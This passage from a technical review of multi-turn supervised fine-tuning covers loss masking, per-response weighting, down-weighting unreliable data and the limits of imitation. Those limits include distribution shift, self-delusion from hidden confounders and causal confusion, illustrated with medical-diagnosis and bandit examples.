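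Contrary to the two earlier papers, they found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher for datasets with long responses relative to prompts. This rests on a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, the weakest correlation possible with so few. The earlier finding has better support and a clearer mechanism. A small prompt weight is worth trying when the responses are short or the examples few, but there is less reason to expect a benefit when the responses are long and the dataset is large.

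All three papers study single exchanges, with one instruction and one response. Their results may not apply to longer dialogues, where a loss on the user's messages would also train the model to predict how people react to what it wrote.

### How much each response weighs

Even when the mask is settled, the responses it covers can have very different influence. Programs usually divide the loss by something, so that it does not grow with the amount of text in a batch. The two obvious ways of averaging a dialogue with $T$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_T$, with $|y_t|$ tokens in response $t$, are

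$$
L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{t} \ell_t}{\sum_{t} |y_t|}, \qquad L_{\text{turn}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{\ell_t}{|y_t|},
$$

where $\ell_t$ is the summed loss of response $t$. For the responses of 10, 40 and 150 tokens, they give these weights:

| Response | Tokens | Share when averaging over tokens | Share when averaging over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5% | 33.3% |
| Second | 40 | 20% | 33.3% |
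| Third | 150 | 75% | 33.3% |

If the first two responses order tests and the third explains the diagnosis, averaging over tokens puts three quarters of the weight on the explanation. Averaging over turns weights the three decisions equally, so each token in the first response counts 15 times as much as a token in the third.

Averaging over turns also changes what the model learns when it fits the data perfectly. Suppose that after one particular history, half the recorded responses are one 10-token answer and half are one 40-token answer, and that the first token distinguishes them. Under a plain sum over tokens, the best model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Averaging by turn gives the first token a weight of 1/10 in the short answer and 1/40 in the long one, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer a probability of 0.8. Dividing by length thus biases the model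 towards short responses. Dividing the summed loss by a number that doesn't depend on the individual response removes this bias.

The same issue comes up between dialogues. In *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the program cuts trajectories into units, each of which is a single decision or a slice that fits the context limit. It averages the masked loss within each unit, then averages over the units it samples. How much a long trajectory counts depends on how the program picks units:

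- Uniform sampling of decisions gives a trajectory of 120 steps 120 times the weight of a one-step example.
- Uniform sampling of trajectories gives them equal weight, so each step of the longer one counts for less.
- Token-weighted sampling gives weight in proportion to the amount of target text, which favours verbose trajectories over terse ones with the same number of steps.

The first stage of NorthCUA's training uses about 100,000 desktop trajectories with 4.2 million steps, 10,000 web trajectories with 280,000 steps, and 40,000 one-step examples of finding a control on a screen. The one-step examples would get 0.9% of the weight under sampling by decision, and 27% under sampling by trajectory if each counted as one trajectory. The developers instead set a sampling weight for each source, so neither figure is the actual share. They do not report an experiment comparing the three schemes.

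Their recipe also makes each response a target only once, even if it appears again as context in a later example. This matters whenever a program splits a dialogue into several examples. If every response in the three examples from the dialogue above were a target, the first response would count three times and the second twice. The first response's share of the target tokens would rise from 5% to 11.5%, and the last one's would fall from 75% to 58%.

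### Giving unreliable responses less weight

A mask of 0 or 1 requires a yes-or-no decision about whether to train on each response. Many datasets are too large for anyone to check, so some methods estimate each response's reliability during training and replace the mask with a weight between 0 and 1.

Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, treat an unusually high loss as a sign of a bad example. Later turns tend to be harder to predict, and one threshold for all examples would penalise long dialogues. The method therefore groups the examples by the depth of their last trained turn, and keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss for each group. An example with loss $\ell$ counts as unreliable if it exceeds the threshold $\tau = \mu + \sigma$, and its weight becomes

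$$
w = \max\left(\epsilon,\ \exp\left(-\frac{\ell - \tau}{\tau}\right)\right).
$$

The floor $\epsilon$ is the 5th percentile of the weights in the current batch, so that no example loses all its influence. The mean and standard deviation start from 640 high-quality dialogues, and unreliable examples do not update them.

Suppose a group has a mean loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the threshold is 1.2. If the floor does not apply, an example with a loss of 1.8 gets a weight of 0.61 and contributes 1.09, while one with a loss of 2.4 gets a weight of 0.37 and contributes 0.88. Above the threshold, examples with a higher loss therefore add less to the total. The weight applies to the whole example, so a good response loses influence if it is in the same example as a bad one.

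Du and colleagues tested ReSURE mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already had conversational training. The model started at 7.13 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations lowered the score to 6.08, while ReSURE raised it to 7.83. With OpenAssistant, which they rated the lowest in quality of their six datasets, ordinary fine-tuning scored 6.20 and ReSURE 7.26. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than ReSURE with M2Lingual, at 7.21 against 7.16. Results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were less promising.

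ReSURE's ablation raises doubts about the cause of these gains. It removed only the loss-based weighting and trained on ChatAlpaca. On MT-Bench-Ext, a longer multi-turn test, ordinary fine-tuning scored 5.99, the version without weighting 6.70, and full ReSURE 6.76. On MT-Bench, the three scores were 6.97, 7.19 and 7.29. Most of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning must therefore come from some other difference between the two set-ups. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best 75% of the examples, as rated by a separate model, raised the MT-Bench-Ext score to 6.68, and combining this filtering with ReSURE raised it to 7.35.

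Other methods weight each token by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives it. *PriFT* (2026) describes three of them. DFT multiplies each token's loss by $p$, so a token with a probability of 0.05 keeps a twentieth of its loss. TALR rescales the weight $p$ and sets a lower limit on it, and ProFit turns the weight into a mask that keeps or drops the token.

All these methods rely on the model's loss, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of the text. A fluent but wrong diagnosis may have a low loss, while a correct order for an unusual test may have a high loss because the model would have ordered something else. That order is then what the model should learn from the demonstration. Down-weighting high-loss text is safer when most of the high loss comes from noise, as in conversations scraped from the web, than when the data comes from an expert who is better at the task than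 the model.

### Setting the mask in a training library

Hugging Face's training library represents the mask as a list of labels, one per token. The label is normally the token itself, but a label of −100 excludes that token from the loss. A developer who wants an unusual mask, such as one that leaves out a bad turn, can supply the labels directly. Otherwise the library builds them from the format of the data and a few settings.

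Which tokens count by default depends on how the developer stores the dialogue. If it is stored as a single list of messages, the loss covers the full sequence, including the user's turns, unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. If it is stored as a prompt and a completion, the loss covers only the completion. With the last response as the completion, the example dialogue would have 240 target tokens in the first format and 150 in the second, compared with 200 under the standard mask.

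The setting that limits the loss to responses requires a chat template that marks where each response begins and ends. The library adds these markers automatically for known model families, such as Qwen3, but users of other models have to check that their template includes them.

Even with a correct mask, the length limit can silently remove tokens that should count towards the loss. By default, the library cuts sequences to their first 1,024 tokens. In a diagnosis dialogue of 1,500 tokens, it would discard the last 476, which probably include the diagnosis. Training would run normally, but the model would be trained to order tests and not to conclude a case. If the loss covers only the final response, a dialogue whose history already fills the limit has no target tokens left and contributes nothing to training.

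The logged loss is a poor guide to masking mistakes, because the library averages it over whichever tokens the mask includes. An unmasked run can have a lower loss than a masked one just because every example contains the same system prompt, which the model quickly memorizes. A more reliable check is to decode the tokens whose label is not −100 in a few prepared examples and read the resulting text.

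## What the loss assumes about the interaction

The next-response loss scores each recorded response separately, given its history. A short derivation shows that imitation under this loss still takes the whole conversation into account. Critics often conclude from the separate scoring that the loss trains a model to handle one step at a time, which is wrong as a claim about imitation.

### Why the loss already covers whole trajectories

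Let a recorded trajectory be $\tau = (u_1, y_1, \dots, u_T, y_T)$, where $u_t$ is a message from the environment and $y_t$ is the response to it. If the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes the responses, the chain rule of probability gives

$$
\log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\text{env}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}).
$$

In the diagnosis task, the second sum covers the patient's complaint and the test results. A result depends on which test the model ordered, but not on the model's parameters $\theta$. The second sum therefore stays the same when training changes $\theta$. The first sum is the next-response loss with its sign reversed, so minimising the loss maximises the probability of the whole trajectory.

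Suppose a recorded consultation has two test orders and a diagnosis. One policy gives these responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with a product of 0.36. Another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, with a product of 0.225. The first policy makes the trajectory 1.6 times as probable as the second does, because the probability of the test results is the same under both policies and cancels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning with this loss as maximum likelihood estimation over trajectories. Among the policies the model can represent, this method selects the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

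*A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), on training agents for advertising, expresses the same fact with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a demonstrator $D$, the divergence between trajectories splits into one term per response:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(P_D \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim D}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \Big].
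$$

Up to a constant, the average loss on the demonstrator's dialogues is the KL divergence of the model's responses from the demonstrator's. The divergence is zero when the model responds as the demonstrator does after every history the demonstrator reaches. The two are equivalent only if the loss is a plain sum over all response tokens. Training on only the final response drops the terms for earlier responses, and averaging by turn changes the weights.

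A learner that matches the demonstrator's trajectories also matches the demonstrator's results. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give the exact relation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. For any scoring of finished trajectories from 0 to 1, the learner's average score can fall below the demonstrator's by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of trajectories. If that distance is 0.05 and the demonstrator diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, the learner diagnoses at least 75% correctly, even though training never scored its diagnoses.

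Training runs with equal losses can differ in quality. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes a model that learns to identify a secret word by asking questions. The training data was 562 games won by Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen for taking the fewest turns. Training on each question as a separate example worked better than training on entire games at once. The paper's two possible explanations are trouble with the Qwen3 chat template and a benefit from learning the earlier questions before the later ones.

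### What is right in the complaint

Supervised fine-tuning can learn more than one path through a conversation, although *Grounded in Reality* (2025), on learning from logs of expert conversations, objects that it "myopically learns a single path". The paper's example is two doctors who ask the same patient similar questions in a different order. Suppose half the recorded doctors ask about fever and then travel, and the other half ask about travel and then fever. The policy with the lowest loss opens with each question half the time and then asks the other, so it reproduces both paths in the right proportions. The loss does not encourage a path that no doctor took, such as asking both questions in one message.

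*ACC* (2026) similarly objects that an agent never learns to combine evidence from several turns, because every loss term except the last trains only the reasoning and tool choice at a single turn. But the last term trains the final answer given the whole history, and attention lets the answer's tokens read every tool result directly. A weaker version of the objection is plausible, since the recorded reasoning often restates the important evidence as it arrives. The model can then predict the final answer from these restatements and gets little practice at going back to the tool results.

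What happens after a response does not affect how training treats it. Response $y_t$ contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ to the update, which depends on the response and its history but not on what follows. Training therefore treats an order that led to the right diagnosis the same as one that led to a wrong diagnosis. Methods that train on outcomes multiply this gradient by a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says that imitation "can reach anything you can demonstrate" but nothing that people can only judge.

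Next-response training therefore produces a good model only if a model that faithfully imitated the recorded responses would be good. That depends on four assumptions about the data.

### The histories met in use resemble the recorded ones

The divergence above is an average over the demonstrator's histories. A history that the demonstrator never reaches has no weight, so the loss does not constrain what the model does there. The model can reach such a history through its own mistakes, or because its users and tools differ from the recorded ones.

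In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example of changed tools. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations of multi-turn tool use. Its success rate rose from 10.6% to 26.7% on BFCLv3 benchmark tasks like the demonstrated ones, but only from 7.1% to 7.6% on variants with a missing function, a missing argument or a very long context. The demonstrations presumably gave the model little practice at noticing that a tool was missing.

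The damage depends on the kind of change. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, most of what the same model had learned from the demonstrations still applied to the benchmark's out-of-distribution tasks. Its success rate rose from 4.7% to 64.1% on those tasks and from 14.8% to 78.1% on familiar ones.

### The record contains what follows from the actions that matter

A hospital record contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If the model orders an ultrasound where the doctor ordered a CT scan, the record has no ultrasound result. Even extensive records have this gap, and the average patient in Qiu and colleagues' simulator training data had 29 examinations.

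The loss needs only the recorded history and response, so training can go ahead without the missing result. But the model cannot learn whether the ultrasound would have been the better choice. Suppose doctors always order an X-ray for a certain complaint and diagnose it correctly 70% of the time. A CT scan might have raised that figure to 90% or lowered it to 50%, but the record, and therefore the trained model, would be the same either way.

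The gap also distorts evaluation. In one test, Qiu and colleagues gave each model a real history and asked for the next examination. For the hospital cases, they counted a suggestion as correct only if the patient had undergone that examination, so a sensible examination that the doctors had not ordered counted as a mistake. They needed their simulator to evaluate whole consultations, but they could compare its results with real ones only for examinations that had taken place. Its accuracy is unknown for the other examinations, which are the reason for having a simulator.

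Changing the training objective does not supply the missing replies. *Grounded in Reality* uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged conversations and their outcomes, and lists the lack of a user simulator among its main difficulties.

### Trying the alternatives: early experience

When it is easy and safe to try actions other than the demonstrator's, a program can carry them out and record what happens. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting data "early experience". For each recorded history $h_i$ with demonstrator action $a_i$, the untrained model proposes $K$ different actions $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$. The program executes each $a_i^j$ from the same point and saves the environment's reply $o_i^j$, without needing a score for the result.

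The researchers tested two ways of using these replies. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict them:

$$
L_{\text{world}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(o_i^j \mid h_i, a_i^j).
$$

This puts the loss on the environment's text, which the standard mask excludes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations follows.

In self-reflection, the model sees the outcomes of both actions and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the demonstrator's action was better. Training then uses the explanation and the demonstrator's action as the target:

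$$
L_{\text{reflect}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid h_i).
$$

For example, suppose a shopper with a budget of \$20 wants a shirt. The demonstrator clicks on one for \$15, and the model proposes one for \$30. The explanation is that the \$30 shirt exceeds the budget. The program mixes these examples with the original demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain imitation on eight benchmarks, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

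| Benchmark (success rate, %) | Before training | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
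| SearchQA (search; F1 score) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

World modelling beat imitation by an average of 5.0 points and self-reflection by 6.5, and both did better than imitation in all 24 pairings of model and benchmark. The methods also helped on unfamiliar tasks. On ALFWorld's out-of-distribution tasks, world modelling raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

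A control experiment suggests that the executed alternatives matter, not just the additional reasoning text. When the model explained the demonstrator's actions without seeing any alternatives or their outcomes, training on the explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Another control used direct preference optimisation, with the alternative actions serving only as examples of worse responses. Its best score was 53.1%, but training collapsed soon afterwards.

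Early experience supplies only part of the missing information. The program records the immediate reply to an alternative action, which may not show whether the action would have led to success. In a clinic, the record would include the ultrasound result but not the later diagnosis. Self-reflection also assumes that the demonstrator chose better. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best with two to four alternatives. When there were many, some could also lead to success, which weakened the contrast with the demonstrator's action.

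Self-reflection did less well in a later test. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own method, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the smaller model scored 72.0% with self-reflection and 66.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model scored 75.2% before any training, 71.2% with self-reflection and 86.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. On ScienceWorld, both models scored about five points lower with self-reflection than with ordinary fine-tuning.

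One plausible reason is that the demonstrations in this test came from a stronger model, Qwen-Plus, and included its reasoning, so explanations written afterwards may have little to add. The demonstrations Zhang and colleagues used for ALFWorld and WebShop had no reasoning. Lei and colleagues did not test world modelling, so their result does not affect the evidence for that method.

### Every recorded response is worth copying

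Suppose a patient reports a week of headaches. The doctor's first response asks whether anyone else in the house has them, and the answer points to carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. The next four responses are courtesies: thanks, reassurance, an apology for the wait and a goodbye. The question is 12 tokens long, and the other four responses are 47 tokens each.

Suppose model A asks the question 90% of the time and has an average loss of 0.50 per token on the courtesies. Model B asks it only 10% of the time but has learned the doctor's manner slightly better, so its average loss on the courtesies is 0.48.

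| | Loss on the question | Loss on the courtesies | Total | Finds the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.11 | 94.00 | 94.11 | 90% |
| Model B | 2.30 | 90.24 | 92.54 | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss, although it misses the carbon monoxide in nine cases out of ten. Averaging by turn would give Model A the lower loss, at 0.402 against 0.422, but only because the decisive question happens to be short.

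If a model could match the doctor exactly, the weights would not matter, because the loss is lowest when the model matches both the question and the courtesies. In practice, limited data or capacity usually forces a compromise between the two, and the weights then affect which one the model matches more closely.

Responses that the model already predicts well have little effect on training, so the loss adjusts somewhat to what the model still has to learn. *PG-SFT* (2026) measured how much turns differ in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Within a trajectory, the median turn had a perplexity of 1.51, and a tenth of turns were above 2.22. These correspond to losses of 0.41 and 0.80 per token, so the top tenth had about twice the median loss or more. *PG-SFT* argues for weighting turns unequally but warns that unexpected style also raises perplexity.

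A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly also copies their faults. If only 60% of the recorded doctors ask about the rest of the household, the model asks 60% of the time. If it instead always gave its most probable response, it would ask every time and do better than the average doctor, so *What Broke & Why* slightly overstates the limit when it concludes that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. But if only 40% of the doctors had asked, a model that always gave its most probable response would never ask. If none had asked, the loss could not reward the question at all, a limit that *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* also points out.

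### The history contains what the demonstrator acted on

A doctor may order a blood test because the patient looks pale. If nobody recorded the paleness, the model has to learn to order the test from a history that gives no reason for it.

A shortened history can also remove the reason for an action. The agent in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) sees only the current screen and its own recent responses. If it needs a code that appeared on an earlier screen, it can only guess, unless one of those responses repeats the code.

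Other developers create the mismatch on purpose. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a simulated user has an explicit mental state, and an "Oracle" assistant informed by that state writes the target responses. The learner sees only the dialogue. The reasoning is that an assistant without this information would have to guess what the user needs and would write worse targets. The learner can benefit if the dialogue contains enough clues to what the Oracle knew.

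### What more dialogues of the same kind can repair

More data reduces the error that comes from having seen too few examples. Foster and colleagues prove this for whole trajectories, provided that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator. Their bound on the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, halves when the number of recorded trajectories doubles. The bound holds even if the demonstrator performs poorly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if no setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator, a gap can remain no matter how many trajectories there are.

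Training on more dialogues can therefore help with unfamiliar histories if the demonstrator occasionally reaches them. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 consultations will appear about 100 times in 100,000, but one that the demonstrator always avoids will not appear at all.

Even if some doctors order the rarer test, the standard loss masks its result, and training does not compare it with the result of the usual test. If doctors ask the decisive question 60% of the time, training on more of their consultations brings the model closer to asking it 60% of the time. When the history leaves out what the doctor saw, more examples improve the model's guess only up to the best guess that the history allows.

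Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their dialogues for ten epochs and saw almost no improvement after the third. They attribute this to a ceiling on imitation, but each epoch repeated the same dialogues, so the experiment does not show whether new ones would have helped. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and compared imitation with early experience, in which the model also tries a few alternative actions. Early experience beat imitation trained on all the demonstrations while using only an eighth of them on WebShop and half on ALFWorld.

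## When the demonstrator knew more than the history shows

If a doctor acts on something the history leaves out, a model trained on the record can only guess when to act the same way. It may then treat its own guess as evidence that the doctor's reason was present. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. A demonstrator's actions are good evidence of what the demonstrator knew, so a model trained to predict recorded dialogues learns to infer that knowledge from the actions. In use, the history contains the model's own actions instead, which carry no such information. A larger model or more recorded dialogues would not help, because the inference is already correct for the recorded dialogues.

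### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record shows which box the demonstrator opened and what was in it, but not what the demonstrator knew beforehand.

Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box opened. The demonstrator opens each box in half of the recorded games, so the trained model opens each with a probability of 0.5. Suppose it opens box 1. If it draws the same conclusion from this choice as from a demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

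$$
P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.
$$

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, although it picked the box at random.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which means that someone set its value instead of observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the time of year, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about it. The notation for an intervention is $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The model opens box 1 with a probability of 0.5 wherever the prize is, so

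$$
P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5.
$$

The probability of the choice is the same in every term and cancels. If $o$ is what the environment returns after the action, the two beliefs are in general

$$
P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\, P(\theta).
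$$

The term that drops out is $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that a demonstrator who knew $\theta$ would take action $a$. The model can still learn about $\theta$ from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took that action.

The game also shows that a model can have the lowest possible loss and still get much worse results than its demonstrator. The trained model chooses each box exactly as often as the demonstrator does, but it finds the prize half the time and the demonstrator always does. The previous section showed that a model that matches the demonstrator's responses also matches whole trajectories. That derivation assumes that the environment's reply depends only on the visible history. Here the reply also depends on the prize's location, which affects the demonstrator's choice but not the model's.

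### How a guess turns into repetition

The false belief does little harm when the model makes only one choice. The standard loss mask leaves out the environment's messages, so a fine-tuned model does not learn to state a prediction of what is in the box. The belief does matter when the model has to act again.

Ortega and colleagues' second example is a five-armed bandit, a set of five slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model's first pull, chosen at random, is arm 3. Before the pull, the probability that arm 3 is the best is 20%. Afterwards the two calculations give:

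| Result of the pull | Belief in arm 3 if the pull counts as evidence | Belief in arm 3 if the pull is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 82% | 43% |
| It does not pay | 33% | 8% |

A model that treats its own pull of arm 3 as evidence becomes more confident that arm 3 is best, even when the pull gives no reward. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best one, so the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6, while the failure divides them by only 3.

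Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each calculation. When the model treated past pulls as evidence, one run settled on the best arm and the other two settled on wrong ones. In one of these two, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and collected five payouts in all. When the model treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

The outcome depends on how much an action reveals compared with its result. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar bandit for 2,000 rounds while varying the demonstrator's error rate and the reliability of the feedback. They found sharp boundaries between settings where the learner matched the demonstrator and settings where it "latched", choosing an arm at random and repeating it indefinitely. Demonstrators who made more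 mistakes caused less latching. In the example above, if the demonstrator pulled the best arm only 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, a pull would multiply the odds by just 1.7, so a failure would outweigh it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, expect the largest delusions when the demonstrator always acts on the hidden fact and the environment's feedback is noisy.

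Both bandit simulations calculate the learner's choices directly from Bayes' rule, so they show what a perfectly trained model would do. A real network may only approximate this. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on several continuous control tasks, where behaviour cloning did worse with access to the history than without it.

### An invented consultation

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients who complain of tiredness have a liver disease. A doctor who sees them can tell by a slight yellowing of the eyes, which nobody writes down. The doctors order a liver test for 90 of these 100 patients to confirm the disease, and for 90 of the other 900 as a precaution. In the record, then, half of the patients who get the test have the disease.

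A model trained on these dialogues learns to order the test for 18% of tired patients. It cannot see their eyes, so only 10% of the patients it picks have the disease. But in the training dialogues, 50% of the patients sent for the test had the disease, so ordering the test raises the model's estimate in its later responses from 10% to 50% before any result arrives.

Suppose the result is slightly raised, which happens in 60% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without. Among recorded patients with this history, 54 of 81 have the disease, so the model diagnoses it 67% of the time. Among patients with the same result whom the model chose to test, only 18% have the disease. The model would diagnose it far too often in these patients, and the low loss on recorded dialogues would not reveal the error.

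*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from ordinary text. A model without information about who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in its training text usually knew the name, so the model may continue the text as if the guess were established.

Chat templates do not prevent this. They separate the user's words from the assistant's, but they put the doctor's recorded orders and the model's own orders under the same assistant label. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token and its intervened version as two different symbols, which the usual chat format does not do.

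### When the problem vanishes

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, a fact missing from the history that affects both the demonstrator's actions and what the environment returns. If someone had recorded the colour of the patient's eyes in the history, the order for the test would add no further information, and the two calculations would give the same result.

The two beliefs also nearly agree when the replies are informative enough. If the liver result were 100 times as likely in patients with the disease, the model's belief would be 99% and the correct one 92%. This is why Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains. The effect is worst in dialogues where the replies are ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

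A hidden fact that affects only the demonstrator's manner is harmless. If some doctors write formally and others casually, a model that has started formally should use that as evidence of which style to continue in. If it ignored its own earlier sentences, it might change style at every turn.

### Teaching on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals. Factual teaching applies to the environment's messages. The model predicts the next message, and the loss is computed from the message that arrives. Counterfactual teaching applies to actions. The model predicts what the demonstrator would do, then samples its own action, which is added to the history. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point. The training program computes the loss from the demonstrator's answer, then discards the answer.

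In the invented consultation, the model orders the liver test, and a doctor who can see the patient supplies the next response. When the result is slightly raised, the doctor diagnoses liver disease in only 18% of cases. The model learns this figure because it, rather than the doctor, chose who got the test. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way treats its past actions as interventions.

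Recorded dialogues alone generally cannot supply this signal. If the model orders a different test from the doctor, the rest of the record no longer fits. The program can't switch to another dialogue in which a doctor ordered that test, because that patient may differ in the very fact that nobody recorded. Even a dataset containing every possible dialogue would have this problem. Vuorio and colleagues prove an exception for infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations in which the hidden fact stays fixed and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. A program could then measure how the environment responds to each action and leave out the demonstrator's choices. A consultation with a dozen responses is far too short to meet this condition.

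Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an imitation method from 2010 in which a demonstrator labels the learner's own histories. (A later section covers how developers collect such labels.) These labels usually serve to prepare the learner for unfamiliar histories, and they become less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator. When there is a hidden common cause, the labels remain necessary even if the learner predicts the demonstrator perfectly.

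Even with these labels, the model does not learn to ask about what the demonstrator can already see. For example, a doctor who can see the patient's eyes never asks what colour they are. Vuorio and colleagues note that a learner that treats its actions correctly is not guaranteed to discover the hidden fact as quickly as possible.

Douglas and colleagues tested a less demanding fix on a small transformer that tries to open a padlock with 15 switches. The last five positions of the code vary from game to game, and only the demonstrators know them. The model learned from the demonstrations to expect the lock to open once it had set those five switches. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. This reduced its delusion, measured as the KL divergence between its predictions of success and the truth, from 1.39 to 0.18. The model learned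 that its guesses often fail, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Another possible remedy is to use a demonstrator that knows only what the history shows. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues generated by a program that asks questions and updates explicit probabilities from the answers. The model's success rate at working out a hidden circuit rose from 0% to 93%, compared with 100% for the program. The training targets also included the program's written beliefs, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the demonstrator's limited knowledge.

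### Causal confusion

A model can also fall into repetition when the history contains every relevant fact. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road the model never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road, and drives better.

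De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that showed the same pattern. A model given the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The misleading input is often the previous action, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as the most frequent form of causal confusion. The robot model Robostral Navigate avoids the problem because it is trained to predict each action without access to earlier ones.

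Causal confusion and self-delusion call for different remedies. The confused driver has picked the wrong cause when a better rule based on the pedestrian was available, so removing the misleading input can solve the problem. To find the right causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then choose the subset by querying the demonstrator or by letting the network act and scoring the results. Removing past pulls from the bandit's record would not help, because the model has already made the best possible inference from that record and needs the pulls to know which arm each payout came from.

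Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some attribute them to covariate shift caused by feedback, since the model's actions change what it sees next. The paper adds that querying the demonstrator is a general but expensive remedy, and that each instance has otherwise needed its own fix so far.

### Tests in language models

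The evidence for self-delusion in language models is much weaker than the theory. Models do seem to give their own earlier answers too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that reconsidered a question after receiving advice had a confidence score 0.21 higher when it could see its first answer. But the fact that a model worked out an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, which isn't true of a random choice of box.

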